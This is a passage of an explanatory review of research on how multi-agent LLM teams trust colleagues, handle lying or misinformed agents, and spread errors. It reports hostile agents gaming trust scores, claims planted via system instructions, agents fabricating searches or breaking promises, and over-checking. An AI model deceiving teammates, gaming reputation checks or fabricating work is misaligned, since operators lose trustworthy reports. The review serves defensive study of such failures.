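| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 |
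| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 |

Most models checked too much. They bought 108 unnecessary tests between them, 61 of which could not have lowered later costs. In one case, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that was expected to save 0.046.

The mistakes came mostly from choosing the wrong response to evidence the models had noticed. Chu and Huang also gave the models 36 pairs of histories that differed in what the partner had done or how it worked. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about whether to change its choice in all 36 pairs, but both of its choices were the best available in only 31. In one pair, the best response to a failed job was a contract that rewards good performance, and the best response to a success was to keep the ordinary contract. Sonnet bought the performance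 contract after a success and a more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure. It was right to buy more protection after the failure, but it bought too much in both cases. The negotiating agents that identified the saboteur and still voted badly had a similar problem.

An agent can also learn about a partner without paying for a test, by giving it work and seeing the result. In a scenario about shipping routes, the model could reserve the routes recommended by two advisers, at an initial expected cost of 1.837, or rely on one adviser, at 1.860. Reserving both would show only whether at least one route had worked, while relying on one adviser would show whether that adviser was any good. That information lowered the expected total cost over three rounds from 9.282 to 8.681. In 15 such scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol always chose the option with the lower total cost, Sonnet did so once, and Haiku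 never did. Yet on seven of the same tasks, when the researchers offered the information as a separate audit, Sonnet bought it every time.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that a current model can make these decisions almost perfectly when it knows the odds. Real teams rarely know them, so the orchestrator usually has to estimate figures such as the researcher's 26.5% chance of failing, and an error in that estimate can matter more than an error in the calculation. The benchmark also ran each scenario only once per model, and it counted unreadable answers as mistakes, which lowered the scores of DeepSeek and Qwen in particular.

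### Does stated trust match behaviour?

Asking agents whether they trust each other would take much less work than building games to test it. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) tested whether the answers are a meaningful measure of trust. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, with each model talking to a copy of itself.

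The researchers tried to build trust through three rounds of friendly small talk, through a prewritten friendly conversation, or through instructions telling one agent that it had a trusting relationship with the other. Some runs combined the instructions with small talk. They then measured trust in three ways:

- **Questionnaire:** 18 questions adapted from a psychological scale for close relationships, such as whether the agent felt secure because its partner would never let it down.
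- **Investment:** games in which the agent could hand over or risk up to $10, $1,000 or $100,000.
- **Persuasion:** whether the agent changed its answer to a contentious question after its partner argued for the other side. The arguments were the same however the researchers had built trust.

The small talk came in eight styles, including humour, compliments and offers of help. On average across the models, every style raised the agents' stated faith in their partner by 7 to 15 percentage points and made them 16 to 18 points more likely to change their answers to contentious yes-or-no questions. But seven of the eight slightly reduced how much the agents invested when the limit was $1,000.

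Buyl and colleagues then compared all 24 variants of the trust-building methods to see whether those that raised one measure also raised the others. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the methods in the same order and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders. The correlation between the two sets of persuasion questions was 0.88, but the correlations between the questionnaire and the behavioural measures ranged from 0.13 down to −0.54. A method that made agents say they trusted their partner more therefore did not reliably make them invest more or become easier to persuade.

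This comparison covers methods of building trust, not individual agents, so it does not prove that an agent's own answers are always misleading. The questionnaire also suited programs poorly, since it asked about their emotional investment in a relationship. The models are now old, and the study did not test whether agents with a long working history describe their trust more accurately.

The persuasion result matters more for security because small talk made agents more willing to accept a partner's arguments, even though it contains no evidence that the partner is reliable. A hostile agent could do the same with almost no effort, whereas in the escape room D could earn trust only by getting puzzles right.

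### Do apologies help?

After a failure, an agent can try to regain trust by apologising. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) studied this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the standard version, each player receives 2 penalty points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives none and the other player receives 10.

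The researchers told two copies of the same model how a previous round had ended. Each agent decided whether to apologise, then read the other's decision and message before making its next move. The table shows what happened when one agent had exploited the other's cooperation and then apologised.

| Model | Apologising agent then cooperated | Exploited agent then cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
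| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

An apology from Claude gave some indication that it would cooperate. When Claude had defected and did not apologise, it then cooperated only 41% of the time. Mistral was sometimes less likely to cooperate if it apologised. After both agents had defected, it cooperated 49% of the time if it apologised and 94% if it did not. Agents did not always keep even specific promises. In one exchange, Claude proposed that both agents cooperate in the next round and then defected while its partner cooperated.

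A second experiment let agents back up an apology by taking on some of their partner's penalty points. After exploiting its partner, GPT-5.5 offered this compensation in 29 of 30 trials, and both agents cooperated afterwards in all 29. Mistral offered it in all 30 trials, but both agents cooperated afterwards in only one. When Claude offered it, both agents cooperated in 3 of 14 trials, compared with 9 of 16 when Claude only apologised.

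Ufeoshi and colleagues did not assign apologies or compensation at random, so their figures cannot show that either one caused the next move. The compensation was also a smaller sacrifice than it looked, because each trial ended after the next move and the transferred points had no further effect. An agent that receives an apology should therefore give it little weight unless it knows how that model behaves after apologizing. The apologizing agent's next few pieces of work are better evidence, and the rule for checking still applies to them.

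## Why do agents believe a wrong colleague or ignore a right one?

Besides a colleague's past record, agents also consider what it says about the current job, which may contradict what others say or what everyone assumed. In August 2026, Anthropic published two experiments on how agents handle such conflicts. In one, the dissenting agent was lying, and in the other, each agent knew something important that its colleagues did not.

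### A liar among four informants

Anthropic's researchers had an agent make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, that depended on things it could not observe. It relied on reports from four scouts, which were scripts rather than language models. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

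The researchers compared the agent with two simple strategies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, even when they conflict. "Learn who lies" ignores the lying scout as soon as its reports contradict those of two other scouts. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally closed more of the gap between "trust everyone" and "learn who lies".

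### Facts that only one agent knows

The other experiment used a design from social psychology called a hidden profile. Four agents discuss two options, such as two investments, and then vote. The facts they all share favour the worse option, while the facts that favour the better one are split among them, so only one agent knows each.

Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, but groups of the other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right in nearly 100% of cases.

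In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) found that the decisive facts often never came up, rather than being heard and dismissed. In one of their 65 tasks, four agents choose between three places of safety, one of which lies across a bridge. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Only the two facts together rule out the bridge.

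Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Making every agent list everything it knew in its first message raised accuracy on 18 of the tasks from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 groups, and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash groups. These agents could use the facts once they had them. People have similar trouble. On three of the tasks, human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start.

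Listing everything is impractical when each agent has read hundreds of pages. Li and colleagues also tried a lighter procedure. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason the leading option might be wrong. Each then sums up the best evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the same 18 tasks to 80.0% and Gemini's to 72.7%.

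*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) criticizes Anthropic's two experiments because Anthropic tested only its own Claude models and released no formal paper, appendix or code, so readers must take many of the numbers from chart captions. It accepts the experiments as evidence that such failures exist, but not as an estimate of how often they happen in real deployments. The experiments' designs support this caution. The researchers chose shared facts that pointed to the wrong answer, which may be rare in ordinary work. The scout test had only one liar, so an agent could find it by siding with the majority. Two liars with the same story would have been much harder to catch.

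### Why more suspicion cannot fix both

More suspicion helps against the lying scout, because an agent loses little by ignoring a source that others keep contradicting. It does harm when the facts are hidden, because the agent then discounts the one colleague who has new information. Anthropic's researchers conclude that making agents more or less suspicious across the board would fix one problem and worsen the other.

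What separates the two cases is whether the other agents were in a position to know. Suppose each informant is right 80% of the time, independently of the rest, and a road is as likely to be open as blocked. One informant reports that it is open, and two others who have seen it report that it is blocked. The chance that it is open is

(0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 20%

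If the other two have never seen the road, their silence is not evidence either way, and the chance is 80%. An agent that ignores every unconfirmed claim treats these situations the same.

A liar can exploit this by choosing claims that nobody else can check. In the purchasing team, only the researcher reads suppliers' websites. It reports truthfully that supplier A charges extra for a longer warranty, and falsely that supplier C is pre-approved. The orchestrator receives both claims unconfirmed, and could tell them apart only by checking A's price list and the firm's own register of approved suppliers.

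*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested how one lying agent affects a team. Five agents, running on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro or Grok 4.5, had to work out where an object had ended up after several moves, and each had seen only some of the moves. When all the agents were honest, most of the team reached the right answer in 72.5% of runs. When one of the two agents that knew the final location lied about it, that rate fell to 14.2%.

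The other witness still told the truth, and the rest of the team mentioned its testimony about as often as the liar's. Yet by the last round, 70.7% of their statements endorsed the liar's location and only 25.4% endorsed the true one. In a third of the stories, the liar claimed that the object had moved once more after its real last move. This lie did more damage than the other two kinds, possibly because it is consistent with what the honest witness saw and adds a later event.

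Yan and colleagues then added three observers to the discussion that had seen none of the moves. In GPT-5.5 teams, wrong majorities fell by 90%, but correct majorities fell as well. The observers mentioned both testimonies but rarely accepted either. Adding observers would be worthwhile if a wrong order does far more harm than a delayed one, but the team still wouldn't know where the object was.

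### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

In 1990, the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published a simple model of how members of a group change one another's minds. In each round, everyone mixes their own starting view with the views they hear:

new view = *s* × starting view + (1 − *s*) × weighted average of current views

An agent's stubbornness, *s*, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight it puts on its starting view. The weights in the average are the shares of attention the agent gives to each member of the group, and they add up to 1.

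Suppose a view of 0 means certainty that the firm should buy from supplier B, and 1 means certainty that it should buy from supplier C. The honest agents all start at 0. A hostile agent stays at 1 and gets a quarter of their attention, while the other three quarters go to the honest agents' own current views. If *s* is 0.2, the honest agents move to 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 in the first round. In the second, they move to 0.8 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.32, because they now hear a little of the hostile agent's view from one another too. They then go to 0.39 and 0.44, and settle at the value *x* that another round leaves unchanged:

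*x* = (1 − *s*)(0.25 + 0.75*x*), which gives *x* = (1 − *s*) / (1 + 3*s*)

The next table shows where they settle, and what happens if the hostile agent gets only a tenth of their attention.

| Weight of starting view (*s*) | Hostile agent gets a quarter of attention | Hostile agent gets a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.09 |

Agents that give no weight to their starting view end up agreeing completely with the hostile agent, however little attention they give that agent. Less attention only delays this. For agents that give their starting view some weight, less attention also changes their final view.

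The formula doesn't account for which agent is right. If the lone agent at 1 were the only one to have read a crucial document, a stubbornness of 0.5 would still keep its colleagues at 0.2. The stubbornness that protects a team from a liar also makes its members ignore a well-informed colleague, as agents did in Anthropic's experiments.

### Does the model describe real agents?

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with teams of four to eight agents answering multiple-choice questions. One agent in each team was told to defend a wrong answer and rebut its peers. After each of ten rounds, every agent rated how likely each option was. The researchers did not give the agents the formula, but fitted its weights to the conversations afterwards. Their version also gives weight to an agent's own latest view, which makes agents harder to persuade.

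Across six language models and two sets of questions, the formula accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' stated beliefs. When the researchers fitted it only to data up to round seven, it accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three rounds. This is a close fit for such a simple formula, but the beliefs usually settled within ten rounds, so the last three may not have been very hard to predict. A tougher test would have compared the formula's predictions with the guess that nothing would change after round seven.

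The model also correctly predicted that a hostile agent does the most damage at the hub of a star network. Abedini and colleagues measured what share of honest agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one, on questions that the team got right without an attacker. On average, 65% switched with the attacker at the hub, 33% when all agents could talk to each other, and 24% with the attacker at the edge of a star.

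### Giving a hostile agent less attention

Making honest agents more stubborn would protect them but also make it harder for them to agree. Abedini and colleagues instead tried to reduce the attention the hostile agent gets. The system's owner tests each agent on questions with known answers, calculates a trust score and puts it next to the agent's name on every message. The other agents are told to weigh each opinion by that score rather than count all opinions equally.

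Agents will probably respond to such labels. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) showed three small models an opposing argument and a description of the agent that wrote it. Changing the description from a poor track record to a strong one multiplied the odds of the model preferring that agent's answer to its own earlier one by 1.8 to 6.7. Changing "an ordinary member of the general public" to "a tenured professor" multiplied them by only 1.0 to 2.2. The models had no evidence for these descriptions, so an attacker that could write its own description would have an easy way to gain influence.

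Abedini and colleagues' defence has the owner calculate the scores, and the agents can't change them. The researchers tested agents in two ways. In a warm-up test, each agent answered ten questions before the real work, and its score was its accuracy squared, so an agent that got 80% right received 0.64. With spot checks, every agent started at 0.5, and the owner updated the scores using a random 20% of the real questions. The table shows the share of honest agents that the attacker won over. In the last two columns, the attacker knows about the warm-up test and answers it correctly.

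| Model | No defence | Spot checks | Warm-up test | Warm-up test, attacker prepared | Both, attacker prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The scores worked well against an attacker that always lies, apart from the spot checks on MiniMax. But an attacker that passed the warm-up test became far more dangerous than one without a score, because its colleagues were instructed to follow whoever scored highest. Such an attacker resembles the eBay sellers who built up a reputation before trying to sell a fake painting. Adding spot checks undid much of the damage, but GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS and MiniMax were still worse off than with no defence.

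The defence also requires an owner who can score every agent and already knows some of the answers. The firm in the laptop example could include a few suppliers whose prices it had already checked. Agents from different companies that meet on an open network have no such owner.

### False information without a liar

A team can also go wrong when all its members are honest but one has read something false. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave one, two or all three members of a team a short passage that supported a wrong answer. The questions covered common sense, general knowledge and moral judgement, and the models were Llama 3.3, GLM-4.7 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B. A false passage on the question's topic lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while irrelevant passages usually changed it by at most 6.

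The three agents then debated, reading one another's answers and revising their own over several rounds. The researchers compared the result with a majority vote among three agents that had read the same passages but never talked. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On the moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded colleagues who would otherwise have outvoted it. With two or three misinformed agents, a vote tends to confirm the error, and debate was up to 24 points better.

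Colleagues who disagreed with a misinformed agent were no more likely to adopt its answer than any other dissenter's. But misinformed agents disagreed with colleagues much more often, so they had more chances to persuade them. Colleagues who disagreed with a misinformed agent also adopted its answer more often when it spoke last (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%).

Becker and colleagues tested two remedies, one of which was a sentence warning agents that the extra information might be unreliable. The warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting when all three agents had read the false passage, and it did not measurably lower accuracy when the passage was true. Agents that are suspicious of a particular kind of source can therefore avoid some of the trade-off that comes with being suspicious of everyone.

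The other remedy was an extra agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. It never raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Its objections may have come too late, because the agents had already stated their solutions. The debates used only passages that two AI judges had confirmed as misleading, so these results apply to effective misinformation.

### Does debate correct errors or spread them?

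Debate might still be useful when nobody has planted anything false, if agents find one another's mistakes. To test this, Batra and colleagues compared debates between three copies of the same model with agents that reconsidered their answers alone for the same number of rounds. The solo agents show how much of any improvement comes from reconsidering rather than from debate.

For two of the models, three rounds of debate were 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a vote on the first answers. For the third, the gain was 0.5 points and not statistically significant. After debate, all three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often than agents working alone did, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. When the agents started split two to one and ended up unanimous, they settled on the majority's original answer 73% to 83% of the time, whether or not it was right.

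Agreement after a debate is therefore weak evidence. To put a number on this, Batra and colleagues calculated how many independent voters three agents are worth:

3 / (1 + 2*r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between the agents' successes and failures. Three agents count as three voters if they err independently (*r* = 0), and as one if they are always right or wrong together (*r* = 1). After twelve rounds of debate on questions where they initially disagreed, the three agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that had worked alone.

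Agents' written arguments can also give a false impression of careful checking. The researchers interrupted agents that had just read their colleagues' messages and made them answer at once. Of the agents that later changed their answer, 49% to 65% already gave the new one when interrupted, before writing any reasoning. Among agents that changed their answer while working alone, only 13% to 35% did so.

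Other small models lose right answers in debate too. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Ministral agents that had solved a hard maths problem abandoned the correct answer 70% of the time after seeing their peers' work. *SLMJury* (2026) used three copies of Qwen3-4B to judge answers. When they disagreed at first, wrong colleagues talked the correct agent out of its verdict in 35% to 40% of cases. Overall accuracy fell only from 87.8% to 87.0%, because the debate stopped early whenever all three agreed from the start.

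These models are much smaller than the ones companies would use for important work, and larger models may be better at keeping right answers. But Yan and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.5 and found that discussion could either help or mislead a team. After the agents had read one another's testimony, three rounds of discussion raised the share of correct majorities by 10.8 percentage points in honest teams, and the share of majorities for the false location by 15.8 points in teams with a liar.

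Discussion helps most when agents know different things, as in the hidden-profile tasks, where no agent could find the answer without hearing from the others. When they all have the same evidence, a vote before they talk is about as accurate as a debate and uses far fewer tokens. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, a debate used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question and a vote used 900 to 4,800.

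## How does one mistake spread through a team?

In most of the experiments so far, several agents discussed the same question. In the purchasing team, each agent does a different part of the job and builds on what it receives, so an error can reach the final order without any agent arguing about it.

### From a misread page to a placed order

In the earlier example of the misread warranty, once the researcher has recorded supplier A's price as covering three years, nobody else opens A's website, so the team relies on that record.

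The analyst uses the line as a premise and recommends A as the cheaper supplier. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error, because the arithmetic is correct.

The writer then shortens the analysis to "Both suppliers include a three-year warranty, and A costs $14,000 less," dropping the source of the warranty claim.

By now the orchestrator has messages from three agents that agree about supplier A. All three rely on a single reading of one page, though they look like separate confirmations. The orchestrator places the order and turns down supplier B. Before that, someone could have fixed the error by editing a line of text. Now the firm has to cancel the order and ask B for a new quote, which may be higher.

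An error cascade is the spread of one false claim as successive agents build on it. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes cascades to three causes: agents treat one another's output as premises, repetition makes a claim seem better supported, and agents store and reuse unverified claims.

A cascade can end in false consensus, in which most of the team keeps holding the same false claim. According to Reid and colleagues, agents that share a model may reach this state by making the same error separately or by moving towards whatever the others seem to think. The purchasing team reached false consensus more simply, because three agents relied on a fourth.

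### What happens at a single handoff

The analyst had no way to notice the warranty error. An agent with its own evidence should do better, and Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. One agent drafted an answer to a question, making its own natural mistakes. A second agent received the draft with the relevant documents or database structure and gave the final answer. The researchers also ran the second agent without the draft to see what it would have answered alone.

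Across five receiving models and five sets of tasks, the draft led the receiver to give wrong answers to 297 (11.1%) of the 2,667 questions it answered correctly alone. In the worst combination of model and task, the rate was 32%. These figures include correct drafts, which did little harm, so the rate for wrong drafts alone must be higher. In 77 of 82 cases that the researchers examined, the receiver gave the same wrong answer as the draft.

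Several obvious remedies failed. The receiver switched to the wrong answer about as often when the researchers labelled the draft as unverified tool output or told the receiver to put the evidence first. Having it answer before seeing the draft did not help either. Pointing out exactly where the draft went wrong worked best, but in a real team someone would first have to find the error.

A team also cannot protect itself by removing the draft that one agent hands to the next. Doing so recovered some accuracy when the draft was wrong, but lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points when it was right. A filter that removes suspicious drafts would therefore have to be accurate. Gong and colleagues estimate that about 66% of the drafts it removed would have to be wrong for the gains to offset the losses on database queries, and 94% on one set of questions about Wikipedia articles.

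The main drafting model, GPT-4o mini, is old. Stronger drafting models made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes could still override correct answers.

### A model of the spread

To get from one handoff to a whole team, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, adapted a model from the study of epidemics. Time passes in rounds, and in each round every agent reads its colleagues' latest output and writes its own. The model has three ingredients:

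- **β (beta)** is the chance that an agent holding the false claim passes it along one link in one round.
- **δ (delta)** is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in one round.
- **A** is a table of links. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*'s output, and 0 if it does not.

Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that agent *i* holds the claim. A colleague *j* passes the claim to *i* with probability β*p*ⱼ, and fails to with probability 1 − β*p*ⱼ. If the colleagues act independently, they all fail with probability ∏(1 − β*p*ⱼ), the product of these terms, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − ∏(1 − β*p*ⱼ).

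An agent holds the claim in the next round if it already held it and did not drop it, or if it did not hold it and a colleague passed it on:

new *p*ᵢ = (1 − δ)*p*ᵢ + (1 − *p*ᵢ) × [1 − ∏(1 − β*p*ⱼ)]

At the start, all these probabilities are small. The factor 1 − *p*ᵢ is then close to 1. The expression in square brackets is close to β times the sum of the *p*ⱼ, because everything else in it multiplies two or more small numbers together. The formula becomes:

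new *p*ᵢ ≈ (1 − δ)*p*ᵢ + β × (sum of *p*ⱼ over the colleagues that *i* reads)

Taking this sum for every agent at once is the same as multiplying the list of probabilities by A. The spectral radius of A, written ρ, is the factor by which such a list grows in the long run each time one multiplies it by A. The claim therefore grows by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ per round. This is greater than 1, meaning that the claim spreads, when

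βρ > δ

In a mesh of five agents, each agent reads the other four. If all five hold the claim with probability *p*, the probabilities for the four agents that each one reads sum to 4*p*, so the spectral radius ρ is 4. Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 to such a mesh, so βρ is 1.48, which is 59 times δ. While few agents hold the claim, the expected number holding it grows about 2.5-fold per round.

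Growth slows as fewer agents are left without the claim. If one of five agents starts with the claim, the full formula gives an expected 49% of the team holding it after one round, 78% after two, 92% after three and 96% after four.

With the same δ, this mesh would stay below the threshold only if β were under 0.00625, or one success in 160 attempts. Almost any mesh whose agents read and use one another's work will exceed the threshold, so it is little help in telling safe meshes from unsafe ones.

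### Why a one-way chain is different

In a one-way chain, each agent reads only the one before it. Each multiplication by A moves the claim one agent along until it passes the last one and nothing remains, so the spectral radius is 0. Since 0 is less than δ, the test predicts that the claim will die out. But when Xie and colleagues ran a chain of five agents for five rounds, 92% of the agents ended up with the planted text.

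The test describes the long run, when nobody introduces the claim again. But suppose the first agent repeats it in every round, as the researcher would if the wrong warranty were in its notes. The second agent then settles at the probability *p* where its chance of picking up the claim equals its chance of dropping it:

β(1 − *p*) = δ*p*, which gives *p* = β / (β + δ)

The fitted values for the chain were β = 0.92 and δ = 0.005, so *p* is 0.995. The third agent reads the second, which almost always holds the claim, and so settles at nearly the same value, as do the fourth and fifth. Even if the first agent stopped repeating the claim, the second would take about 138 rounds to reach an even chance of having dropped it, long after the firm had received its laptops.

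In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace an error along the routes it can take between agents. They run each job twice, once normally and once with an error inserted, and another model scores how much each agent's input and output changed. They use these scores to estimate how much of a change in an agent's input carries through to its output. They then multiply the estimates along each route and add up the results. Each call to an agent counts as a separate step, so a loop becomes a longer route.

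In the purchasing team, the researcher's error can reach the orchestrator directly, through the analyst, or through the analyst and then the writer. If each step passes on half of the error's effect, the total effect on the orchestrator is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125, or 0.875. The two indirect routes add 75% to the effect of the direct message, although they contain no new evidence about the warranty.

Yu and colleagues tested their method on six team designs and three Qwen models. They used it to rank the test conditions by how strongly an inserted error should change the final output, then compared that ranking with the measured one. The average correlation was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match, while a direct regression reached 0.47. The method needs paired test runs of the team and a reliable judge of how much the text changed, so it takes more work than calculating a spectral radius.

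### Planting a claim in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues also measured how far a single claim spreads in small teams built with six popular software frameworks. They planted a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They counted an agent as having adopted the claim if it repeated or relied on it, but not if it rejected it.

In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the claim by the end, even though some teams included an agent whose job was to review the others' work. In the sixth, LangChain, average adoption was 89.2%. The claim moved down the chains one agent at a time but reached every agent in the meshes within three steps.

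Where the claim started made a large difference in the two frameworks with a star structure:

| Framework | Adoption when planted at the hub | Adoption when planted at a worker |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

The hub writes to every worker, whereas a worker's claim reaches the others only through the hub. But the epidemic formula would not predict such a large gap. With the β of 0.67 that the researchers fitted to a star, a worker's claim would usually reach the hub within a round or two and the other workers soon after. The links into the hub were probably much weaker than the links out of it, perhaps because workers read the hub's messages as instructions while the hub reads theirs as reports. In the purchasing team, this would make an error by the orchestrator more dangerous than the same error by the researcher.

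The 100% figures probably overstate how easily an ordinary mistake spreads. The researchers put the claim in the agent's system instructions, which come from the operator and so carry more weight than other text. A misread warranty arrives as an ordinary message from another agent. When Xie and colleagues inserted false claims as plain messages, the claims rarely reached the team's final product, except with one combination of framework and task, where they reached it in 46.7% of runs. They succeeded far more often when framed as company policy or an urgent security fix. The 100% results are therefore most relevant to errors in the operator's instructions, such as an old price list in the orchestrator's prompt.

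The values of β and δ need even more caution. To fit them, the researchers used a meaningless random codeword and counted an agent as infected once its output contained it, but an agent can copy a codeword without accepting anything as true. They also fitted two numbers to just four points on each average curve, so a close match was likely. The fitted β ranged from 0.37 in the mesh to 0.92 in the chain, which suggests that an operator cannot measure β in one team and use it to predict spread in another. Xie and colleagues themselves describe the threshold as a heuristic rather than a calibrated predictor of risk.

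Their last measurement was of how much contaminated work a team produces before a correction arrives. When the correction came at step 2 of a software project, the team had produced an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work. The average rose to 2.9 rounds by step 4 and 3.9 by step 6. These figures measure how much work someone would have to review or redo, not whether agents also become less willing to accept a correction.

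### Mistakes that nobody planted

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for where errors began in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Most of the tasks were questions that required web searches or calculations. For each run, a Claude model read the whole record and identified the earliest error that led to the failure, each point where an agent reused it, and any evidence against it.

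The errors usually began early. In the larger of the two collections, which supplied 88 of the 95 runs, the median error entered 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap before it became visible was 67% of the run. Across all runs, the median number of recorded hops between the origin and the visible failure was five, with a range of two to eight. A hop is a point where an agent reused the error, so some hops were within one agent. Typically, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it.

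About 42% of the errors were bad decisions by agents that had adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a search that the agent never made. Agents misread or overlooked information in 11% of the errors, as in the researcher's warranty error. In the larger collection, errors of this last kind took a median of 8.5 steps to surface, compared with 5 for fabrications.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven of them. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its context and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, one agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

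An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents tried to recover in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these attempts fully removed the error. A new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form.

Going back to an earlier point would often have failed too. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the plan, the task description or the stopping rule was faulty, and the restored agent would have followed it again. An independent checker that read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of runs, according to the annotating model, but nobody reran the tasks to test this.

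No one checked all these judgements by hand. In the 88 runs where people had already marked the decisive mistake, the model's choice of origin was within one step of theirs 59% of the time. Some runs also had a second cause of failure. In 26 of the larger collection's 58 runs from one system, a content filter crashed the orchestrator, and in 25 of those the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Most importantly, Wang and colleagues studied only failures, so their results cannot show how often teams catch an error in time.

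### When agents correct errors

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains without selecting for failure, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics such as DNA, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own version. The researchers split every answer into separate claims and used reference facts and another model's judgement to score each claim from 0 to 1, with higher scores for weaker support.

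In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. The next table shows what happened to the claims at each handoff.

| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% | 35.2% |
| Weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| Kept | 24.7% | 17.9% | 21.3% |
| Amplified | 8.9% | 5.6% | 7.3% |
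| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| True claim distorted or removed | 3.4% | 4.1% | 3.8% |
| Changed in some other way | 2.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

Agents corrected or weakened more than half of the claims and amplified only 7.3%. But part of the improvement came from deleting claims, and agents also damaged some true ones. Factual accuracy, which the researchers scored separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

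The fall in the score also overstates how much the agents corrected one another. The average scores for each model match those for each position to six decimal places, which means that GPT-5.3 always went first in these chains and Llama 3 70B always went third. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the change of model. In a separate test that varied the order, which gives a fairer comparison, GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it went first and 0.326 or 0.338 when it went last. Reading earlier answers seems to have helped it by about 0.08 to 0.09, less than the 0.15 in the main result.

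Corrections are also easy to miscount as errors. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examines an experiment in which three agents planned a trip and the booking agent was told to keep reporting the wrong destination. When other agents pointed out the error, the automatic judge counted their reports as errors. In a study that makes this mistake, errors will appear to spread most in the teams that are best at catching them.

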